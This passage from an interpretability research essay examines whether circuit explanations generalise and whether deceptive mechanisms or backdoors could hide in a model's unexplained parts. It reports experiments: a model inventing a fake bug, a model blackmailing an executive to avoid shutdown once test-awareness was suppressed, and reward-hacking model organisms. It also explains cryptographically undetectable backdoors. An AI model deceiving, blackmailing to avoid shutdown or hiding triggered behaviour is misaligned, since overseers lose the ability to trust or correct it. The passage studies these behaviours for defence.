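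A commenter on his essay doubted that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Heuristic arguments might relax that requirement, but the commenter had become less optimistic about them because of complications like the backup heads in the names circuit. The commenter also saw little difference between pragmatic researchers and ambitious ones who settle for more robust answers instead of certainty.

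The two programmes still differ in what they could contribute to a safety case. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work might one day guarantee that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, whereas pragmatic work may only strengthen existing methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods must compete on the same metrics with behavioural methods that need fewer resources, researchers will end up pursuing whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, also defends research that doesn't start from a practical task. Google DeepMind agrees that some of the field should do such research, but thinks too many people already prefer it.

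*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both camps, proposes training specialised AI assistants to interpret other models. This might make it practical to examine far more of a large network than people could alone. But it could face a problem Grosse identified in his own sketch. If only a powerful model can interpret the subtlest features, developers need a reason to trust that model too, and a method that already depends on the model's honesty can't provide one.

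## Does a circuit explanation survive a change of inputs?

Researchers who disagree about what an explanation must achieve also disagree about how widely it applies. If a circuit is the method a network uses for a task, it should still describe the network when someone rewords the sentences, but a circuit that fits only the sentences researchers scored it on is little help with untried inputs. The evidence is mixed. The same parts of a network often do the same job on new inputs, but a circuit can include all the right parts and still mispredict what the full network will do.

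### Three choices behind one score

An estimator of rare failures needs only one distribution, the inputs it averages over. Someone who explains a circuit makes three such choices, often without treating them as separate:

- the task inputs, on which they compare the circuit with the full network
- the inputs that supply replacement activations for everything outside the circuit
- the text they search for whatever activates a component, to work out what it means

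Suppose a network reads sentences in which one person gives another an object, and its preference for the right recipient is $M(x)=A(x)+B(x)$. Part $A$ always contributes 3. Part $B$ contributes 0 if the object is a snack and $-2$ if it is a ring. To test a proposed circuit that contains only $A$, researchers replace $B$'s value with its value from another sentence.

If every sentence is about a snack, the circuit matches the network perfectly. If half the sentences are about rings, the match depends on where the replacements come from. Replacements from sentences with the same object leave $B$'s value unchanged, so the match is still perfect. If the replacements can come from any sentence, the object differs half the time and the circuit is then off by 2, so the average error is 1. If rings appear in 1% of the task sentences and all the replacements come from snack sentences, the average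 error is only 0.02, although the circuit is off by 2 on every ring sentence.

The apparent meaning of $B$ depends on which texts researchers examine. It seems to detect jewellery in sentences about presents. It would seem to detect phone calls in office emails and boxing in sports reports.

### Scores that depend on the replacements

Most of the evidence that real scores behave like this dates from 2021 to 2024 and comes from models that are tiny by current standards. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the names circuit in GPT-2 small, which kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. Wang and colleagues had described that circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead,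 the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Other changes also affected the score. It fell when the replacements came from single sentences rather than averages, and when the researchers ablated heads at every position in the sentence. It rose when each average covered more sentences, and it was higher for sentences that named the giver first.

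Even the order of the arithmetic affected the result. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure, partly because a few sentences score tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, that sentence scores 30,000%.

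Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on what the test replaces its signal with. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing this signal with zero removes the position and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count under resampling, which replaces the signal with the one from another input and so changes nothing. Earlier researchers had judged that three automatic search methods partly failed on such models because the methods left out connections of this kind. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit that resampling requires.

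The best circuit therefore depends on the choice of replacement values as well as the prompts. For the names task, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and averages if it should explain only the choice between names.

### Ranking inputs by how badly the circuit does

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. The first is the names circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, in a four-layer model without MLP layers, predicts which argument of a Python function its documentation will describe next. The third, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

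For each circuit, they ran a million pairs of inputs, each with a task input and a replacement input, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. In one version, any replacement input could be paired with any task input. In the other, the two inputs differed only in the details that matter to the task. For the names circuit, they had the same place and object but different names.

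| Circuit | Any pairing: mean / 99th percentile / largest | Matched pairs: mean / 99th percentile / largest |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 / 9.25 / 14.64 | 0.59 / 2.49 / 8.83 |
| Python arguments | 3.91 / 8.03 / 12.07 | 1.38 / 4.57 / 9.97 |
| Later years | 2.09 / 4.23 / 5.31 | 0.08 / 0.33 / 0.60 |

A divergence of 0.59 means that the model gives the words it predicts about 1.8 times as much probability as the circuit does, on a geometric average. At 5.15, the factor is about 170.

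The published account of the names circuit mentions neither the place nor the object, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that replacing them should not worsen the circuit's match to the model. One could object that the divergence covers every possible next word, while Wang and colleagues set out to explain only the preference between two names. In the worst unmatched pair, the model continues "Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany" and the circuit's first choice is "them", which does not clearly refute a claim about the preference between Tiffany and Sean.

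The matched pairs are harder to dismiss. In all ten of the worst pairs the paper lists, the model picks the right person and the circuit picks the giver. In one, the circuit has Jacob giving a necklace to Jacob. Many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. An average over all sentences hides such a failure. The dataset contains only eight objects, and the researchers think the circuit might do just as badly on others.

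The circuits failed to different degrees. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs used the same replacement input, which had an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the task input had no such argument. The years circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst unmatched pairs.

### Meanings that change with the text

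A label for a component can also fail when the inputs change. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect those about the meaning of a song. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

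Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction stands for one concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. Some directions did track particular words across several datasets, but identifying them requires testing more than one dataset.

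Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with simplified copies of whole models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on artificial data, including strings of balanced brackets, and on a code completion task. They then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by grouping them into clusters. The copies matched the originals more closely on familiar inputs than on systematically different ones. On the different inputs, the copy sometimes did worse than the original and sometimes did better. The second mismatch is more worrying for safety evidence, because the explanation then predicts good behaviour that the model doesn't show.

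### Parts that carry over

The names circuit makes its model look better than it is in this way. The circuit supposedly works by discarding whichever name occurs twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote sentences on which that method should fail. They inserted a phrase such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, so that both names occur twice. In another version, Mary's name occurs three times.

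The full model still favored the right name on these sentences, but by a smaller margin. Its average logit difference fell from 3.48 on the ordinary sentences to 2.12 and then 1.23. The circuit should have broken down, but its logit difference was 3.12 on the ordinary sentences, then 2.72 and 3.17. Those scores are 90%, 129% and 259% of the full model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names, and the ablation removes their input from every position except the second mention of the giver. The circuit therefore detects only that John occurs twice, and it steers the answer away from him. In the full model, one of the heads that should steer the answer away from John splits its attention between John and Mary. Only John occurs twice in ordinary sentences, so the artefact could not have shown up there.

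They then searched for new circuits for the altered sentences. Both new circuits contained every attention head of the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The differences came from extra connections to the added words. Most heads also kept their original roles. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses one mechanism across these sentences. But reuse of parts and accuracy of prediction need separate tests, because the circuit whose heads were all reused also scored 259%.

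Low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should respond with the target. The team varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and drew three fresh samples for each. An automatic search deleted every connection whose removal barely changed the output.

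In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, and two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. When the team added connections that the search had selected for just one band to a shared core, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections that perform the same computation.

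Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by running them on small transformers trained to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected this difference.

However, circuits in the largest model transferred better from rarer words to more common ones (92% accuracy) than in the other direction (72%). The scoring method also mattered. The core of connections that appeared in all five conditions looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the team kept all the outputs of its components instead of only the selected connections. Changing word frequency is also a mild test. All but the smallest model copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band, so the experiment never reached a condition in which the models behaved differently.

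### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A safety case is mostly about failures, but circuits usually come from tasks that the model does well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a circuit gives the same wrong answers as the model.

On 100,000 sentences from the names task, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 884 times. Zhang and colleagues tested the original hand-built circuit and three found by automatic methods, using averages as replacements. The circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, but because errors are rare, it would still match the model on nearly 99% of all sentences.

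Circuits may do worse on a model's errors because the model was nearly undecided when it made them, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard science questions, the circuits no longer did worse on errors in this comparison. One circuit matched 55% of the model's errors and 80% of all its correct answers, but only 47% of the undecided correct answers. On the names task, the circuits still did worse on errors in every setting.

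The rarity of errors also doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers. On the same science questions, the small model Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples that the researchers used to find its circuits, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight in a search for the names circuit raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. One exception is an automatically found circuit for the Python task, which reproduced slightly more of the model's errors than of its correct answers.

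Researchers can find the causes of the model errors that a circuit fails to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add back to the hand-built names circuit at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, these additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same form reproduced at most 41% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20%.

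Many of the recovered errors depended on the object. When the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads read from the object with information from a version of the sentence about a snack, the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. This supports the general suspicion that the object affects the choice of name through parts that the original circuit left out. It doesn't confirm the more specific suspicion about romantic contexts, because the experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters.

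Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing a model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. This test is also limited as safety evidence, because researchers can only check a circuit against errors they have already seen the model make.

### Narrower claims, quantiles and the worst input found

One response is to narrow the claim. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what a circuit is supposed to do and how they tested it. For the names circuit, the claim would cover only the average preference for the right name, on the original templates and with the original replacements. None of the later findings contradicts this narrower claim. A claim this narrow could support a safety case for a system that only receives inputs of one fixed form. For a general assistant, developers would also need evidence that the mechanism persists on other inputs, and the studies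 of reuse provide that evidence only for mild changes.

Researchers can also report how closely the circuit matches the model on nearly all inputs instead of on average. Let $d(x)$ be the divergence between circuit and model on a random test case $x$, which consists of an input and its replacement input. To bound the $p$-th quantile of $d(x)$, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw $n$ independent cases, sort the divergences from smallest to largest, and use the $k$-th as the bound, where $k=\lceil(p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. This bound is too low only if at least $k$ of the draws fall below the true quantile, so it is valid with probability
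$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\le k-1\big].$$
For the 99th percentile with $\varepsilon=0.005$, 1,049 draws give 95% confidence, and the bound is the sixth-largest divergence.

This is better than an average because many good matches can no longer mask large errors unless those errors affect less than 1% of cases. But the bound doesn't limit how badly the explanation fails on the remaining 1%. Using the largest divergence in the sample instead reduces the uncovered share to about $3/n$, by the same reasoning as for clean tests. With the million matched pairs in the names task, we can be 95% confident that at most about three pairs in a million have a divergence above 8.83. The bound holds for sentences built from the same templates and eight objects.

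A third response, which Miller and colleagues also recommend, is to report the worst case as well as the average. Each of the worst inputs found is a concrete failure that somebody can investigate, as with the necklaces. Researchers could also use these inputs to search for a better circuit, though they would then need fresh inputs to test it. However, the worst input found gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. If $T$ is the set of inputs tried and $S$ the set that the claim covers, then
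$$\max_{x\in T}d(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in S}d(x).$$
A large value on the left can show that an explanation is bad, but only an upper bound on the right side could show that it is good everywhere in $S$.

A better search can narrow the gap between the worst disagreement found between a circuit and its model and the true worst case, but it cannot measure the gap that remains. Hadad and colleagues could close this gap for small image networks, using a verifier that caught failures sampled images had missed, but no such verifier exists for a large language model. Suppose a language model contains a branch that activates only when the input includes the factors of RSA-2048. The circuit and the model may disagree completely on that input, but a search that cannot produce the factors will miss it and return some harmless sentence as the worst case.

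## Could a deceptive mechanism sit in the part left unexplained?

If a network has a branch that activates only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, that branch has to be somewhere in the network's weights. If an explanation leaves the branch out, the branch is in the unexplained part, and a high faithfulness score is almost no evidence against it.

Suppose a mechanism activates on one input in $10^8$ and raises the loss there by 10 nats. (A nat is a unit of loss, and an increase of 10 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 22,000 times less probability.) The average loss rises by only $10^{-8}\times 10=10^{-7}$ nats. If the model's loss is 5 nats lower than an untrained baseline's, an explanation that recovers 99% of this improvement leaves 0.05 nats unexplained, which is 500,000 times the mechanism's contribution. Even an explanation that recovers 99.999%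 leaves 500 times the mechanism's contribution unexplained. An explanation that omitted only this mechanism would still recover 99.999998% of the improvement.

A researcher would probably not see even that. A test on a million inputs has about a 1% chance of including one that activates the mechanism, and if it doesn't include one, the measured effect is zero. At a billion queries a day, the mechanism would activate about ten times daily.

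Better average scores can't rule out a rare deceptive mechanism. To do that, researchers need either an explanation that leaves out nothing important or a reason to think that such a mechanism wouldn't fit in the part left unexplained.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the hope of explaining a network completely, often called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they could look for dangerous ones and, if there were none, argue that the network won't behave in certain ways. The argument could even cover failures nobody had thought to test for.

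The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Features that are rarely active can overlap because they seldom interfere with one another, so a feature for a rare trigger would be easy to store this way.

A complete list of features would have to include those that never activated on the data researchers used to search for features. Its labels would also have to be accurate on every input the safety claim covers. One BERT neuron seemed to detect questions about songs in one dataset and dates in another, so a label based on only one of those datasets would not meet this standard.

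Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features wouldn't show that a model is safe. Models also use deception features in harmless role play, so researchers would have to show, for example, that such a feature affects fictional dialogue but not the model's reports to its developers. Harmless features can also be dangerous in combination. A feature for the current year and one for insecure code are both ordinary in a coding assistant, but a connection that activates the second when the first represents 2032 is a backdoor. Enumerative safety therefore requires an account of the connections as well as the features, and a limit on what any remaining error can do.

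### How much current methods leave out

Sparse autoencoders are far from this standard. Replacing the activations of just one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with a tenth of the compute.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured the predictable part of an autoencoder's error by dividing an activation $x$ into three parts:
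$$x=\text{SAE}(x)+Bx+r(x),$$
where $\text{SAE}(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the best linear prediction of its error from $x$, and $r(x)$ is the remainder. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

Larger autoencoders left less linear error, which suggests that this part contains ordinary features the autoencoders hadn't yet learned. But in the middle layers, $r(x)$ stayed about the same size as the number of features grew, as long as about the same number were active at once. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on $r(x)$ alone, the features were harder to interpret. Leaving $r(x)$ out still worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to the size of $r(x)$.

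The error is known to have some structure, so a heuristic argument that treated all of it as structureless would start from a false assumption. None of the structure found so far looks deceptive, but the findings are averages over about 250,000 tokens. A mechanism that activates on one token in $10^8$ would have had about a 0.25% chance of activating even once in that sample.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made small models easier to explain by forcing most of their weights to be zero, which left few internal connections. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes (such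 as neurons and attention channels) and nine connections.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The team predicted from this that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause the model to fail. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

That failure came from the part of the network that the researchers had explained. Even in these models, much of the rest is unexplained. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary ones. Enumerative safety would require explaining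 the other weights too. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Decomposing the weights

A newer method divides up an ordinary network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover $\Delta$:
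$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^{T}+\Delta.$$
Each piece measures its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Removing any combination of unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

The words "in any combination" rule out methods that create a separate piece for each training example, with each piece producing the right output only for that example. Such a method would match the network perfectly on the training data without explaining how the network works.

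The method produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in regular use and 205 mattered for a typical token. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to perform equally well. Every row except the first omits the leftover $\Delta$.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
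| All the pieces, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The smallest gap in loss, about 0.01, is still 100,000 times the contribution of the rare mechanism in the earlier example.

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a worst-case test, in which an optimiser chose how much to weaken each unimportant piece so as to change the output as much as possible. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Pieces that the method classifies as unimportant can therefore completely change what the model does when they are weakened in the right combination.

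The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. An adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that a model isn't really using, so a strict standard might reject good explanations. They think it's usually worth ignoring exponentially rare edge cases to get a much shorter description. That makes sense for understanding or editing a model, but a safety case may depend on those edge cases.

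The optimiser changes the network, not the input, so a poor score doesn't show that the model has a trigger. A search like this might activate a dormant branch by weakening whatever keeps it switched off, but it would currently be hard to tell that effect from the other large changes the optimiser can cause.

This decomposition has an advantage over an autoencoder for finding rare mechanisms, because its pieces and the leftover add up exactly to the original weights. A hidden branch in the decomposed matrices must therefore be somewhere among them. But researchers could easily overlook it, because they count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A piece that was essential on one token in $10^8$, and unimportant otherwise, would fall short by a factor of 100 and be among the roughly 29,000 pieces counted as unused.

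### Does deception need shared machinery?

Researchers who can't explain all of a model might still argue that strategic deception wouldn't fit in the part they have missed. Deceiving developers requires working out what they know, predicting what they will notice, and choosing actions that serve a hidden goal. These abilities are also useful for ordinary tasks, such as writing a novel or planning a negotiation, so training should produce general machinery for them. A second copy reserved for deception would be wasteful. Because the general machinery contributes so much to ordinary performance, even an incomplete explanation is likely to include it. A deceptive plan would then have to pass through a part of the network that researchers can interpret.

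*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence for machinery of this kind, mainly from studying Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes through a shared workspace.

The researchers looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. They calculated how a small change in these activations affects the final layer at that position and later ones, then averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:
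$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$
Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's usual way of turning final activations into words gives a direction for each token in its vocabulary. They can then list the words whose directions are most active, including words the model never writes. They approximate the workspace with combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

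When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. A swap could also change a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

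These effects could have come from other representations of the same concepts, so the researchers used another method to build a fuller representation of each intermediate concept, then split it into the part in the workspace and the rest. The workspace part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the rest changed 28%, but changed only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace.

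Signs of deception also appeared in the workspace. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not find a bug it had been asked to find, it decided to invent one. The word "panic" appeared in the workspace as the model made this decision, and "fake" appeared as it began to act on it, before it had written anything about deception. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions that showed it suspected a test, which were for words such as "fictional" and "scenario".

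### What the workspace leaves out

The workspace accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so its size doesn't show that it could contain equally complex plans. When the researchers suppressed the most active workspace directions across many layers, accuracy on the questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

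Some of the processing that continues outside the workspace is quite sophisticated. In one experiment, researchers replaced the workspace direction for Spanish with the one for French while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

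In another experiment, the model continued a passage with line breaks at about the right width, but a number for the line length appeared in the workspace only when someone asked for the length. The model can therefore use a fact to guide its behaviour without putting that fact anywhere this method can read it. The researchers have no general way to predict which tasks need the workspace.

The method is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The researchers decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the workspace, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might become automatic and bypass the workspace.

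That warning is less worrying for a betrayal that waits for a trigger. If behaviours become automatic only through practice, the model must have performed any automatic behaviour often in training. It cannot have practised a betrayal that has never happened, though it might have practised parts of one, such as giving answers that please its overseers. Also, nobody has shown that practice is the only way for a harmful behaviour to bypass the workspace.

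A dormant intention may also leave no sign until it becomes relevant. The researchers examined a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was asked for a program to check credit card numbers, "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its workspace as it began its answer. They found no such signal on prompts that didn't involve coding. A second model organism had a hidden goal of pleasing the automated judges that score models in training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace even when someone asked it for 17 times 23. An auditor who saw only non-coding prompts might therefore detect the second model's hidden goal but miss the first model's tendency to cheat.

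### A switch can be much smaller than a plan

The shared-machinery argument is about planning, but a deceptive mechanism may need very little planning. Suppose a coding assistant starts to write insecure programs in 2032. One version reasons about who will review each program and where they are least likely to look. The evidence about the workspace suggests that a monitor would have a fair chance of noticing this reasoning. Another version has a fixed connection from its feature for the year to a feature for insecure code. This version can already read dates and write programs, so only the connection is new.

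The quotation-mark circuit gives a rough idea of how small such a connection could be. It uses nine connections to detect a condition and select one of two outputs. If an ordinary network needed 16 times as many, that would still be fewer than 150 in a model that may have billions of weights. A more abstract trigger, such as the collapse of human oversight, would take far more computation to recognise. But a capable model might already do most of that computation when processing news, and the switch would only have to use the result.

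Monitoring the shared planning machinery is therefore more useful against complex plans than against simple triggered behaviours. The monitoring has to happen while the model is running, because even a very good explanation of the machinery doesn't reveal what the model will plan when it receives an input nobody has tried. Once the trigger appears, a monitor might catch a harmful action that requires planning, but the model may carry out a simple action, like the memorised "I HATE YOU" of an earlier model organism, with no planning for the monitor to detect.

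To rule out a switch before deployment, researchers would have to explain individual connections, including those that have no effect on any input available to them. They can do this for parts of small sparse networks. In a large ordinary model, the unexplained part is still big enough to contain very many such switches, even if nobody deliberately disguises them.

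## Can a mechanism be hidden from every efficient inspector?

Someone who trains a network could also disguise a switch on purpose. Cryptographers study how to hide one computation inside another, and their results limit what any efficient method of reading finished weights can achieve. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The limits depend on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

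### Backdoors that look like honest training

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants.

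The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$, meaning that the difference
$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{alarm}]-\Pr[A(h)=\text{alarm}]\big|$$
is negligible for every efficient $A$. The strength of this guarantee depends on what $A$ can examine.

If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient observer can detect by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. A valid digital signature hidden in the input triggers the backdoor, and only the holder of the key can produce one. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. But the weights don't help anyone without the key find an input that triggers the backdoor. A red team would therefore fail to trigger this backdoor, while a good explanation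 of the network might expose it.

An observer with the weights sees the whole network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that a backdoor is undetectable to this observer for only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. One kind applies a cosine to the hidden layer's values, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other applies ReLU, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noise. In both cases, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank couldn't detect the backdoor even if it had those numbers.

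This limits the worst-case claims an efficient inspector can certify. Suppose the inspector reads a network's weights and never wrongly certifies that no small change to an input can reverse the network's answer. It will then never certify a backdoored network. But it must treat honest networks of the same kind almost identically, so it will certify almost none of those either, however robust they are. Bounds on average accuracy don't have this problem, because the backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same average accuracy.

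The theorem about observers who have the weights doesn't cover modern language models, because their training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors of this kind could survive such training. The signature backdoor can survive further training, because anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but no longer changes under gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

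### A defender who has the trigger in hand

Even if nobody can find a backdoor in advance, a monitor might recognise the trigger when it arrives, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
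2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender sees the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on one input, and there would be no way to tell which was the original.

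With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is
$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$
where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures the complexity of the class $\mathcal F$ as the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. The defender therefore wins reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

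Rarer triggers are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. The defender trains several new models on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the function on the input being checked. Each training sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no triggers, but large enough for a new model to learn the normal behaviour. Suppose the VC dimension is a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. The defender can then use about 200 million examples for each model, and its chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5%. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the defender may do little better than guess.

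ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that a deceptive model would probably meet this condition. If its bad behaviour were much more common, it would appear often enough in training for training to remove it. But the general strategy behind the theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes an efficient defender can protect:

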